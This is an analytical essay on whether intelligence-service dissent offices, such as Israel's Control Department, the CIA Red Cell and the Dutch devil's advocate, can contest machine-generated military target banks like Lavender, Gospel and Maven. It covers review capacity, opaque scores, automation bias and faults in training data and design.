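# Can intelligence dissent offices challenge machine-generated target banks?

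## Dissent offices and target banks

A dissent office is a standing unit inside an intelligence service whose job is to contest the service's own conclusions. Israeli military intelligence has had one for about fifty years. The CIA set up a comparable unit in 2001, and Dutch defence intelligence did so in 2008. These offices developed around the strategic estimate, a written judgement for national leaders on a large question such as an enemy's intentions.

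A target bank is a list of people, buildings or sites kept as candidates for attack. Analysts used to fill these lists largely by hand. Israel and the United States now also use software that proposes entries, and the number of entries has risen steeply. Each proposed entry, or nomination, rests on an intelligence judgement that may be wrong, such as that a man belongs to an armed group or that a building houses a command post. An intelligence estimate is the same kind of judgement on a much larger scale, so people have begun to ask whether dissent offices, which were built to challenge estimates, could also challenge nominations.

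### Three offices

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and caught it largely unprepared. Aman, the Military Intelligence Directorate, had considered war unlikely almost until the attack. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not fight before it had the aircraft and missiles to strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. They saw the armies massing but interpreted the build-up to fit that belief. On 21 November the government set up a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the country's chief justice. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* records that the inquiry's brief covered the information about the enemy's moves and intentions and how officials had evaluated it.

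The Control Department (*mahleket ha-bakara*) came out of that failure. The fullest account of it is a Hebrew book of 2023, Maarachot's *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"), which David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza wrote for the Israeli army's publishing house. They trace two other reforms to the same shock: the "other opinion" document, in which an analyst can put a disagreement on paper, and deliberate competition between the research arms of different agencies. Their case for having an office as well is psychological. Analysts stake their identity on their intellect, so they defend their judgements, and few people notice their own blind spots unprompted. "Without an institution of supervision, there is no culture of supervision" is the book's motto, in the English of Kobi Michael's review, INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* (January 2024). ("Supervision" is another translation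 of *bakara*.)

The United States drew a similar lesson from the same war but did less about it. William Colby, then head of the CIA, proposed a formal challenge mechanism for American intelligence. According to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, an article in the CIA's journal, the proposal led to neither a unit nor a procedure.

The Control Department is part of Aman, as is the far larger Research Division whose estimates it contests. Colonels ran the department for much of its history, until Tamir Hayman, as head of Aman, made it a civilian body. In an INSS review, Michael stresses how much depends on three people: the heads of Aman, the Research Division and the department. Even, Kashi and Israel, who all served in the department or led it, give no headcount in *הבקרה דרך ארבעה סיפורים* ("Control through Four Stories"), but in its third chapter they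 call the department small and its cost negligible. They add that if the department's value lay in out-predicting the Research Division, it would make sense to replace the division with the department.

The department produces a small number of written reports, each typically challenging a single estimate. Yossi Ben Ari, a former senior officer, has described one such job from the early 2000s, on whether Yasser Arafat had deliberately started the second Palestinian uprising. Ben Ari shut himself in a room for about a month, searched all the intelligence for an order from Arafat, and found none.

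The low output is partly a choice. Sternberg and colleagues concede in the Maarachot book that a small body cannot write on every subject or keep up with events, but they also warn against trying. If an office criticises one subject too often, it loses the trust of the analysts who work on it, and if it covers too many fields, its criticism carries less weight. If it publishes too little, people forget it exists. Sternberg and colleagues also report that heads of the department who tried to reach beyond estimates, into operations or intelligence collection, struggled to win legitimacy there and to meet the required professional standard. They advise taking on such work sparingly, when superiors order it, and mainly where it relates closely to research.

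The CIA's Red Cell dates from the days just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the agency's director, George Tenet, wanted people who would think differently about terrorism. Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration* (2021), which draws on his experience as a senior CIA manager, describes a small cell staffed mainly by the agency's own analysts. It began with terrorist threats, later covered most regions and topics, and was still running in 2021. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on such units, said at the Council on Foreign Relations launch event, *Red Team*, that the cell started with "about six or seven people" and that, by design, none was a terrorism expert. The CIA stamped the cell's papers differently from ordinary analysis so that readers would not confuse the two. An account of the founding on the blog Isegoria mentions three-page memos, including one on how things might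 look from Osama bin Laden's cave.

The Dutch Defence Intelligence and Security Service created its devil's advocate in 2008. The small team has full access to the service's information, reports directly to the director and discusses its findings with the analysts concerned. *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence*, by Alexander Claver, who holds the post, gives the only yearly output for any of the three offices, a rough "dozens of reviews annually" in the early years. Claver has an obvious interest in the office's reputation, but the claim is modest and there is little reason to doubt it. The team's work later spread from finished reports to the whole process of producing intelligence, as *Devil's Advocacy within Dutch military intelligence (2008-2020)* (Claver and van de Meeberg, 2021) also describes.

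### Four ways to contest an estimate

The offices argue the opposite of what others believe less often than the name "devil's advocate" implies. The Maarachot book, building on a 2017 article by two officers of the Control Department, distinguishes four stances a challenger can take toward the leading argument, meaning the view that currently prevails in the service.

The department's best-known product is the opposite case, which Israelis call *ifcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite stands to reason". The challenger takes the leading argument and inverts it. If the Research Division holds that Hamas does not intend to start a round of fighting this summer, the challenger argues that it does. The challenger gathers every observation, assumption and argument that supports the inverted claim and deliberately leaves out whatever contradicts it. The paper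 then goes to the decision-maker, who has two complete arguments to weigh. The challenger does not have to believe the paper. If Aman's leaders find the opposite case reasonable, they have less reason to trust their own estimate and ought to reopen it.

The Control Department's work on southern Lebanon shows how much effort dissent on one question can take. In 1998 Israeli troops still held a strip of the area, and Aman's position was that leaving without Syria's consent would bring more attacks, now aimed at Israel itself. On 27 March the department issued an opposite case. According to Even and colleagues' summary, it argued that a unilateral withdrawal would significantly reduce attacks on Israel, at least for the next few years. The department based this argument on each party's interests. Hezbollah, Syria and Lebanon had wanted Israel out for years and would not risk bringing the army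 back once it had left. The Shia population of the south wanted to rebuild after a long war. Syria could expect Israel to retaliate for attacks on Israeli territory. Little of this rested on new intelligence reports. The department issued a second opposite case in May 1999 and four further papers between February and May 2000, making six papers on the question in twenty-six months. Papers in the formal opposite-case format were rare, and Even and colleagues think their rarity gave them weight.

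In a parallel or "shadow" estimate, also called Team A and Team B, the challengers write what they actually think. They have the same intelligence as the Research Division, but interpret it independently and publish their own conclusions. If the two estimates agree, the decision-maker can act with more confidence, and if they differ, the discussion can concentrate on the differences. The rivalry may also make both sides more careful. But the challengers need to know the material nearly as well as the analysts who work on it every day.

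With the alternative question, the challenger asks about something else without disputing the leading argument. The paper still sets out a full thesis, but one that is neither parallel nor opposed to the prevailing view. The challenger looks for blind spots, which may be information the service already holds but nobody has put together, or missing information whose absence nobody has noticed. The Red Cell's early memos on how bin Laden might see the world seem closest to this stance, though the CIA did not use the Israeli vocabulary.

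Peer review is the most modest of the four and resembles the academic kind. The reviewer lists in writing where the argument is weak, strong or unclear, without claiming that the estimate is right or wrong. The Dutch office belongs mainly in this category, since Claver describes its aim as testing the logic and consistency of an assessment, not proving it wrong.

The book sets the stances side by side in a table, from which the following is adapted.

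| Stance | Relation to the leading argument | What the challenger writes | Direction of reasoning | Main quality required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite case | Reverses it | A full thesis | From the general to the particular | Creativity and imagination |
| Parallel estimate | Runs alongside it | A full thesis | From the particular to the general | Rigour |
| Alternative question | Departs from it | A full thesis | From the general to the particular | Creativity and imagination |
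| Peer review | Examines it in depth | A list of observations | From the particular to the general | Rigour |

Most of this work requires a leading argument to challenge, and one can be hard to find. An opposite-case paper has to open with a concise statement of the prevailing view, but analysts often write so cautiously, or mix so many claims together, that no such statement can be extracted. Sternberg and colleagues give the example of an estimate that the likelihood of war has risen because of the risk of miscalculation. A reader cannot tell whether the likelihood is now high or low. If war comes, the analysts can say they predicted it. If it does not, they can say that they never called it likely, or that their warning helped to prevent it. The challenger may therefore have to reconstruct the argument from presentations and meeting minutes, or borrow a clearer version from the press or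 academics, before contesting it.

### What fills a target bank

A target nomination is a claim that a particular person or place is a proper object of attack, and it is specific enough to be true or false. The problem is with the reasons behind the claim. Someone can ask an analyst why they nominated a house, but when software nominates it, the reasons may amount to a score and a set of weighted data points, with no written argument.

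A nominated target is supposed to pass checks before it is struck. In US practice, vetting tests the intelligence behind a target, while validation tests whether striking it is lawful and serves the commander's aims. An entry may stay in the bank for months or years, and in that time a family can move into a building or a fighter can leave an armed group.

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) nominates buildings and other structures as targets. In a November 2023 statement on its website, the Israeli army described it as a system that quickly and automatically extracts current intelligence and passes a recommendation to a human analyst. The stated goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. In principle, then, the army stores and attacks only targets that a person has confirmed.

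Lavender nominates people as targets. Almost everything publicly known about it comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published by *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in April 2024 and based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to those officers, the system learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for similar traits across the population of Gaza. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed wing. Traits that raised the rating included changing phones often and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Each of these traits is a signature, a measurable pattern used as a proxy for what an analyst wants to find. People with high enough ratings became candidates for attack, so the length of the list depended on the threshold officers chose and how broadly they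 defined a militant.

The army disputes this account. In its April 2024 reply, it denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack.

The Maven Smart System is broader than either. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to develop software that picks out objects in drone video. The present system, built chiefly by Palantir, combines those detections with satellite images, radar and other data on one map. Staff can mark a detection as a possible target and take it through the later steps on the same screens, up to the choice of a weapon. Maven does not produce target lists by itself, but it plainly shortens the path from a detection to a nomination.

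### How many targets

The most quoted comparison comes from Aviv Kochavi, who stepped down as Israel's chief of staff in January 2023. He told the news site Ynet that June that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that its new "machine" produced 100 a day once it went into use in the fighting of May 2021, and that the army attacked about half of them. This comparison somewhat overstates the software's effect because it sets a year of routine work against days of war, when intelligence flows faster and commanders ask for more targets. Kochavi was also describing the output of a whole targeting directorate, with hundreds of soldiers using AI, including Gospel. Nobody has published how much Gospel would add if everything else stayed the same.

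The largest Israeli figure has weaker backing. Abraham's sources, six anonymous officers, said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. The army, as noted above, rejects their description of the system. The figure is also a peak and would have changed with the threshold. But six officers are a fair number of witnesses for a secret programme, and they described in detail how the list worked. The figure is best read as an order of magnitude, meaning tens of thousands of names in a population of a little over two million.

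An early official figure for Maven is much smaller. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that machine-learning tools had helped to narrow down targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria earlier that month. Reported totals for the 2026 Iran war are much higher, with 13,500 US strikes, and some 5,000 targets in 96 hours, or about 52 an hour.

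These last two figures describe the pace of a campaign but are poor measures of what any software nominated. A count of strikes leaves out nominations that someone rejected or no aircraft reached. It may include sites that planners identified years earlier without AI, and one target can take several strikes. The figures do show how quickly a modern air force can draw on a target bank, and so how little time would be left for a challenge that started only after the strikes began.

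### The question and four answers

The Control Department's traditional work is very different from all this. Treger places that work on two scales in the *הבקרה בעידן המידע* chapter ("Control in the Information Age") of the Israeli book. One scale runs from the enemy to the service itself, and the other from the "production floor", where raw data becomes intelligence, to the finished product. The department has concentrated on the enemy and on estimates that are nearly finished. In a target bank, the nearly finished products arrive by the hundreds or thousands, each only a few lines long.

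There are four main answers to whether organised dissent can still be useful when there are so many conclusions to contest. The first is that it cannot, because an office that contests a few dozen judgements a year cannot contest thousands of nominations. The second is to challenge the system that produces the nominations, meaning its data, labels, definitions, model, thresholds, databases and working rules, so that one finding can change many nominations. The third is to build an automated challenger, software that searches for reasons why a nomination may be wrong. The fourth is to keep the single-target challenge, in which a person contests one nomination on its own evidence, and to limit the software's output to what people can examine in that way.

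## The case that scale defeats dissent

Pessimists think a dissent office can do nothing useful about a target bank that software fills, and they have three independent arguments. The first is that there are too many nominations for people to contest. The second is that a machine's nomination contains no reasoning to contest. The third is that people who work with a fast system stop questioning it, and their service stops expecting them to.

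### Capacity

Yossi Ben Ari's review of Arafat's part in the second Palestinian uprising gives an idea of how much time careful dissent takes. One camp in Israeli intelligence held that Arafat started and steered the violence, using Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount to create a crisis for political gain, while another held that events dragged him along. After about a month with the evidence, Ben Ari concluded that Aman's leaders had no basis for blaming Arafat, though the Maarachot book leaves open whether Aman had simply failed to collect the order Ben Ari was looking for.

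Lavender's list reportedly held 37,000 names at its peak, and one Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds per name. At that rate, one person could get through the whole list in about 206 hours, or just over five 40-hour weeks. That is slightly longer than the month Ben Ari spent on one claim about Arafat.

The table extends the calculation to longer reviews and two other workloads. One is the 2026 American air campaign against Iran, which hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense. The other is a constant 1,000 nominations an hour. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directs the US agency for satellite intelligence, gave that rate for Maven in March 2026. The calculations assume 2,000 working hours a year and eight-hour shifts.

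| Time per nomination | One pass through 37,000 names | 13,000 targets in 38 days | 1,000 nominations an hour, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | One person for two hours a day | 17 people a day |
| One hour | 18.5 person-years | 43 people a day | 3,000 people a day |
| Eight hours | 148 person-years | 342 people a day | 24,000 people a day |
| One month | About 3,100 person-years | About 7,100 people a day | About 500,000 people a day |

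No dissent office is nearly large enough to review every name. A unit of seven, roughly the Red Cell's original size, would need more than two and a half years to give each of the 37,000 names an hour, and 21 years to give each a working day. But an army could give every name a full day within a year by assigning 148 analysts, and Israel's targeting directorate already has hundreds of soldiers. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024), a critic of Lavender and Gospel, similarly thinks their lists might have been a useful place to start if the army had employed enough analysts to examine every recommendation.

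Recruiting qualified reviewers is harder than filling posts, because reviewing intelligence from Gaza requires good Arabic. Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*, which summarises a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, reports that engineers and technologists made up 60% of Unit 8200 by October 2023, double their share a decade earlier. The increase came partly at the expense of Arabic specialists. Many of the reviewers would have to come from Unit 8200, because it is the signals intelligence unit that developed Lavender. An army can train more Arabic speakers, but that takes longer than the first weeks of a war.

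Software that gathers data could in principle give analysts far more time to examine doubts. Before Maven, analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, according to its founding director, Drew Cukor. The US Army has mostly used the gain to work with fewer people. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people matched the output of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. If the army had kept those 2,000 as reviewers, they could have spent eight hours on each of 37,000 names in under three weeks. This estimate is generous, because many of the 2,000 were support staff, but it suggests that armies partly choose to be short of reviewers.

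Some of the people involved describe limited human review as a choice. One Israeli officer defended the use of Lavender on the ground that, for a junior militant, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". The commander of Unit 8200 had already argued in a pseudonymous 2021 book that a targeting machine would remove a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets (quoted in AllSides' *‘Lavender’*, 2024). A commander with that view is unlikely to ask for 148 more people to approve targets.

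Tempo is a harder problem than volume. A modest staff will get through a list of 37,000 names if the army is willing to wait. But if 1,000 nominations arrive every hour and each takes an hour to review, 1,000 people must be at work at every moment, or 3,000 a day. Extra staff also do little to shorten each review. Ten reviewers cannot finish an eight-hour review in 48 minutes, because much of the work consists of following one lead to the next. The target may move in the meantime. Speed is also much of the reason for buying the software, and even a one-hour review would lose some of the time saved. In testimony to Congress, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, listed shorter targeting timelines among Maven's achievements in the Iran war.

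Elliott estimates how much time lawyers had to review targets in Gaza. The Israeli air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its October 2023 campaign, or 36 an hour. Starting from an estimate that the command responsible for Gaza had at most 50 lawyers, Elliott guesses that about ten were on duty for targeting at any time. Each would then have had about 17 minutes per target, which Elliott considers too little for careful work. Cox, a former US military lawyer, replied under the article that not every target file needs a lawyer, and that well-trained commanders can settle many legal questions themselves. That is a fair objection to counting only lawyers, and some of the sites had probably passed review before the war. But Cox did not dispute the pace of the strikes, and whoever checked the targets had to keep up with it.

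The figure of 1,000 an hour describes what Maven can produce, and nobody has shown that any staff has acted on nominations at that rate for long. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a research report that calls 1,000 "tactical decisions" an hour the "ultimate goal". If a cell of 20 ever reached it, each member would have 72 seconds per decision. American forces in the Iran war struck about 14 targets an hour on average. A military that reviewed only what it was about to strike would need 43 reviewers a day to give each target an hour, which is hardly a burden for an air force. The opening day would have needed about 125 reviewers.

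Much of the review can also happen before there is time pressure. Whether a man belongs to the armed wing of Hamas seldom changes from one hour to the next, but his location often does. Israel reportedly used separate software for each. Lavender rated people, and a system called Where's Daddy?, which The Conversation describes, alerted the army when someone on the list came home. A challenger could therefore contest a man's membership while his name was in the bank, leaving only the question of who was in the house for the last minutes before a strike. Early review is not possible when software picks out a vehicle in live drone video and a crew attacks it shortly afterwards. With unlimited staff, the capacity argument would fail for most of a target bank, but it would still hold for targets like that.

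### Form

The argument from form would hold even if every nomination could have its own dissenter. A dissenter has to state the prevailing view before attacking it. Former heads of the Control Department interviewed for the Maarachot book said this starting point matters more than anything else in the work. The prevailing view is hard to find in a cautiously written estimate, and harder still in a score, which contains no sentences.

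Lavender's ratings reportedly drew on phone and WhatsApp habits and, according to The Jerusalem Post, also on frequent changes of address and whether a person's name appeared in Hamas files. If a man scored 83 out of 100 and the threshold was 80, a dissenter who saw only the score could say little more about the case against him than that he resembled known militants closely enough to be treated as one.

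The dissenter could still write an opposite case, pointing out that people in a war zone lose phones and leave homes, and that a WhatsApp group may exist for a street or an extended family. The paper would be plausible, but about as plausible for nearly everyone else on the list, including the real militants. The Control Department's 1998 paper on Lebanon was useful because it concerned one decision and the interests of particular parties. Thousands of near-identical papers would not help a commander decide which names to remove.

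Peer review does no better, because a reviewer has to find the weak steps in an argument, and someone who sees a score of 83 but not the weights behind it cannot tell which trait mattered. Former senior officials also told the *Washington Post* that intelligence reports for Israeli commanders often did not show whether information came from a human source or from AI. One of them, quoted by Ynet, was not sure that whoever wrote the report knew.

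But a nomination is specific enough for further intelligence to refute it, and a challenger can sometimes do that without knowing the machine's reasons. A parallel estimate, for example, starts from the raw intelligence. Ben Ari worked in much this way. The Maarachot book treats his review as an example of the empirical approach, in which the challenger looks for evidence that would confirm or refute a claim. A challenger could check the man with a score of 83 in the same way, by asking who has been using his phone and whether any human source places him in a unit. Common Dreams reports the officers' testimony that the army did not require anyone to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the machine had chosen a person. But parallel estimates take hours, so this answer to the argument from form still faces the argument from capacity.

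The army could also insist on written reasons. Before the war, according to Ynet, analysts in Unit 8200 had to verify a target with at least two independent sources and keep the data current. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it could enter the bank. Even if the written reasons only named two sources, a dissenter could ask whether they are independent, how old their information is, and whether they concern the same man.

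I would not count on a language model to restore the missing argument by writing the reasons, even though Maven already includes such models. A model can produce a fluent explanation that does not describe what produced the score. A dissenter would then be disputing the explanation while the score stayed the same. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, make a related complaint that current systems give answers in ordinary language that hide the layers of computation underneath.

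The model itself is a better place to look for the leading argument. Elliott describes Lavender as a classifier built on the claim that "a Hamas member has X, Y and Z attributes". In Elliott's deliberately crude example, the attributes are being male, being of fighting age, and having a connection to someone in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. A dissenter could write a strong case against that thesis, because the same description fits many clerks and relatives of members. The officers described a real dispute of this kind. One of them said in The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to bring up police officers and civil defence workers.

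Extra staff would not solve these problems, because a thousand dissenters who see only the same score of 83 have no more to work with than one does. They need either to see more of the basis for the score or to challenge the definition used to produce it.

### Habit

In the best-known testimony about Lavender, an officer whom Yuval Abraham calls B. reported spending 20 seconds on each target and checking dozens a day, adding no value as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". Common Dreams also quotes B. as saying that officers at first checked the machine's output for mistakes. Later they came to rely on it and confirmed only that the target was a man, which they could do by listening to a voice.

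Other officers said that commanders shouted for more targets, and one officer reported trusting a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier. Unit 8200 had checked a random sample of Lavender's output and estimated that it was 90% accurate. The Guardian reports that the army approved Lavender's sweeping use as a recommendation tool on that basis. An officer who knew all this had official grounds for trusting the next name Lavender produced, and little reason to think that doubts would be welcome.

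Some researchers doubt that the checks were so short. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call the early reports of operators having only seconds "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. The army says that analysts examine targets individually, but Elliott points out that its reply did not explicitly deny the 20-second routine, and Fortune (2024) describes officers in general, not only B., spending seconds on verification. Kahn and colleagues' explanation is also compatible with B.'s, because commanders may have accepted a level of error and officers may have checked quickly as a result. I take 20 seconds as a credible description of what some officers did at one stage of the war, but it is not an average for the whole list.

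B.'s figures also suggest that lack of time was not the whole explanation. Fifty checks of 20 seconds each take less than 17 minutes. An officer who spent an eight-hour shift only on those 50 names could have given each more than nine minutes, though B. surely had other work, perhaps including the estimates of civilian harm that followed each approval.

The same thing may happen in another army with different rules. In GZERO Media (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, describes an American artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first. He ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and many of those targets may have been correct, but a targeter who cannot see why the machine flagged a target cannot tell whether it is correct.

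International lawyers Woodcock and Dorsey identify three pressures on the people who use these systems. Speed shortens the time for each decision, scale increases the number of decisions, and what they call cognitive outsourcing leads people to rely on whatever the interface presents. Operators remain, but their job shifts from examining intelligence to ratifying outputs, which makes both human and machine mistakes harder to notice. They argue that the "friction" engineers try to remove from targeting is where people verify, doubt and consider the law.

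Woodcock and Dorsey do not discuss dissent offices, but their argument implies that a service that measures itself by how quickly a detection becomes a strike will come to see its dissent office, which it created to add friction, as a fault in the process. Their evidence comes from legal analysis and press reports, above all on the American strike on a school in Minab. It makes the mechanism plausible but does not measure its strength.

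Tzachi Davidi's history of information systems in Aman, which Maarachot published, shows how such a change can spread through a whole service. It draws on interviews with commanders, researchers and technical staff. For decades, Unit 8200 sent its findings to Aman's researchers as numbered reports. Each report named the people who had worked on it, and one officer answered for its quality, accuracy and timing. Senders had a duty to pass on what mattered, and recipients to read it.

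From the 2000s, Aman brought in email and then shared platforms modelled on Facebook and WhatsApp. Researchers gained access to raw material and began searching it themselves. Later, machine translation let them read much of it without a translator. Davidi calls this a move from "push" to "pull". Work became faster, and target production did especially well because it was a priority and commanders could measure it. But in a pull system nobody has a duty to deliver a particular item, and a researcher who misses something may never find out. Several people may see a report without any of them being responsible for it.

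Aman also lost an informal kind of dissent. After the 1973 war, commanders in Unit 8200 began going over the researchers' heads when they thought an important report was getting too little attention. Davidi calls this a protective belt and thinks it made the researchers more careful, because none wanted 8200 to catch them missing a warning. This practice weakened as 8200's senior commanders turned to cyber operations and stopped regarding the intelligence as theirs. People who objected to the changes became known as conservatives and an "old guard". Ynet, again citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the unit's turn towards technology involved dismissing officers who criticised the adoption of AI.

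The service had already changed in this way when it adopted machine learning. Davidi writes that people at first approved the machine's products, but the quantity and pace made the approvals shallow, and in some cases they almost disappeared. The technical units that develop an algorithm are not responsible for the intelligence it yields, and other bodies have only a limited ability to criticise its output. This is the most direct evidence that the habit argument applies to the Control Department's own parent service, but it is brief. Davidi says that secrecy, among other things, prevented a deeper analysis of AI, and the detailed part of his history covers email and databases. His account therefore gives strong evidence of how responsibility faded, but much less of what Lavender or Gospel contributed.

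Some experimental evidence suggests that the habit is not inevitable. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right in some rounds and wrong in others. The researchers compared the results with those of 702 young, university-educated members of the public who had done the same task three years earlier.

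The cadets changed their answers only a little over half as often as the public did, and whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference to them. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, meaning over-reliance on a machine's advice, and that training may be part of the reason. But the cadets had also done much better in the practice rounds, so they may just have had more reason to trust their own judgment.

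The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. That would be sensible if the label were accurate, but here it was uninformative, because the researchers varied the correctness of the advice separately. Lavender had a similar label, the 90% figure from Unit 8200's sample, and the experiment gives some reason to think that even careful officers would check its output less carefully after seeing that figure. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, so people may supervise a better machine less well. The experiment was a twelve-minute survey with ten rounds and a few bonus points as the reward, so it cannot show how reviewers behave after a thousand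 names.

CSIS is more confident about the American system, and says Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement. It infers this largely from the interface, which lets people check the labels AI assigns. The targeter in Manson's account had a similar interface. To judge whether rigour survives, one would want to know how often reviewers reject nominations and how often those rejections are correct.

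The habit argument applies most strongly to officers who approve nominations all day. A dissent office is outside that routine and has no quota of targets to fill, so its members could review forty nominations in a week and still be curious about each one. But they would depend on the rest of the service for access to the data and for colleagues willing to admit mistakes, and Davidi describes both as weakening.

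Unlimited staff would only partly counter habit. Each reviewer would have more time and perhaps less pressure, but would still see the same recommendation with the same official endorsement. Having more reviewers might even make each one feel less responsible for the result. Davidi proposes that Aman study how its systems affect the people who use them and build in ways to correct the damage. Aman may have begun something like this. According to Ynet, Unit 8200 has been recruiting more Arabic speakers since October 2023, and some of them are assigned to evaluate and criticise its AI systems.

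## The case for challenging the system that generates the targets

A dissent office that could never contest 37,000 names individually might still be able to make a system-level challenge to the definition, training data and threshold that put those names on a list. Lavender was a single system, so one fault in it could have affected thousands of people.

In the sixth chapter of the Maarachot book, Clareta Treger, a major in the Israeli reserves, makes the fullest argument for this approach from inside a dissent tradition. Treger discusses machine-based intelligence in general and does not mention target banks. But the faults Treger lists can occur in any system that learns from data, so most of the argument also applies to systems that generate targets.

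### From the finished product to the production floor

Treger's two axes run from the enemy to the service itself, and from the finished product back to the production floor. An inquiry into which phone records a model was trained on would fall at the service and production-floor ends, far from the Control Department's usual papers. Treger thinks the department may need to do much more such work, and accepts that this would leave less time for its classic papers.

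One reason to challenge the system is the volume of data it can use. Collectors and researchers used to read a limited number of reports and know them well, and a reviewer could read the same ones. Treger cites measurements from 2010 at one collection organisation, whose staff dealt with fewer than 1% of the reports in its databases and sent researchers fewer than 1% of those. Researchers therefore saw fewer than one report in 10,000. Software can draw on the rest, but its conclusions depend on material that nobody has read, so a reviewer cannot check them by retracing an author's reading.

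The other reason is that people make the important choices early. They decide which database to use, what counts as an example of a militant and which traits to measure, and none of these choices are visible in the finished product. People also tend to see a machine's number as more objective than a colleague's opinion. Treger worries that analysts will hide behind such numbers without being able to explain them, and concludes that reviewers can no longer wait for a nearly finished product.

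Challenging the system partly answers the objection that a score contains no argument. Treger concedes that an algorithm's output is hard to dispute, but points out that people can still check how reliable the data are and how well the question was translated into things a machine can measure. The people who built the system made many decisions, and a dissenter can ask for the reasons behind them.

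How much of this is written down depends on the system's design. Elliott thinks people set the attributes that Lavender looked for. If so, a dissenter could ask for the list. The 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, which Abraham describes in the Lavender investigation, recommends that people choose the traits at first and that the machine later find more by itself. With that design, a dissenter would have to test the system to find out what it had learned.

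### Faults in the data and in the design

Treger lists five faults that come from data and four that come from an algorithm's design. The table's last column applies them to a target bank. These applications are hypothetical, although testimony about Lavender makes several plausible.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Possible form in a target bank |
|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | The data do not represent the cases in question | The known militants in the data are mostly senior ones |
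| Filtering | Someone leaves out relevant databases or dates | The training data stop before the war |
| Data leakage | The training data contain clues that real cases will lack | Militants' files include surveillance that began after they became suspects |
| Unreliable data | Data are wrong, partial, old or planted by the enemy | A phone number still points to its previous owner |
| Data management | Storage and cleaning reflect the staff's assumptions | A database records "Hamas affiliation" but not what kind |
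| Wrong signatures | The measurable pattern does not match what analysts want to find | Contact with militants stands in for membership |
| Abrupt change of context | Conditions suddenly differ from those in the training data | War makes everyone change phones |
| Slow change of context | Reality drifts away from the training data | An armed group gradually changes how it communicates |
| Feedback loop | The system learns from its own mistakes as if they were facts | The army records everyone it strikes as a militant and trains on the records |

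Treger thinks selection bias may be worse in intelligence than elsewhere because services like to rely on a few excellent secret sources, which see only part of the picture. Lavender may have had a similar problem. The officer B. told Abraham that before the war Israel did not routinely track junior operatives and did not know who they were. An earlier version of the software had reportedly found commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. If the model was trained mainly on the militants Israel already knew, it was being used to find tens of thousands of people who may have lived and communicated quite differently. Nobody has published what the training data contained, so this remains a suspicion.

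Data leakage is less intuitive. In Treger's example, someone trains an algorithm to predict who will carry out an attack, using data on people detained for terrorism. The algorithm learns that arrest strongly predicts an attack, although in many cases the arrest came after the attack. Such a model can look perfect in training and then perform badly on the people it is meant to assess, all of whom are still free.

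The translation into signatures probably matters most for targets. No sensor can record whether a man belongs to an armed wing, so someone has to choose signatures that sensors can record, such as phone contacts or changes of address. If those signatures instead pick out people who work for the government or have many acquaintances, better data will only identify those people more precisely.

A signature can also stop working suddenly, as in Treger's example of the move from routine to emergency. The Unit 8200 commander's book recommends treating a change of phone every few months as suspicious. In peacetime that might help distinguish a man in hiding from his neighbours. But as one officer told Abraham, "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time." The same trait would then raise the scores of displaced families, even though nobody had altered the software. Unit 8200 may have corrected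 for this, since The Guardian reports that it refined the algorithm and its search parameters in the first weeks of the war. Slow changes are harder to catch because there is no particular day on which the model fails.

Treger warns that a feedback loop may make the error impossible to find, because each round of training seems to confirm the last. There is no public evidence that Lavender learned from the results of its own strikes. Treger also warns that users come to assume that information missing from the data does not exist. If a system collects only incriminating traits, a man's job as a nurse may never count in his favour.

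### Reviewers inside the producing units

A small department cannot watch every production floor, so Treger proposes a "control network". Designated people in the units, whom Treger calls trustees, would check quality where the work happens. They would share practices, criteria and a map of the main risks, and receive tools and training. The department itself would recruit from several disciplines and become much more technical.

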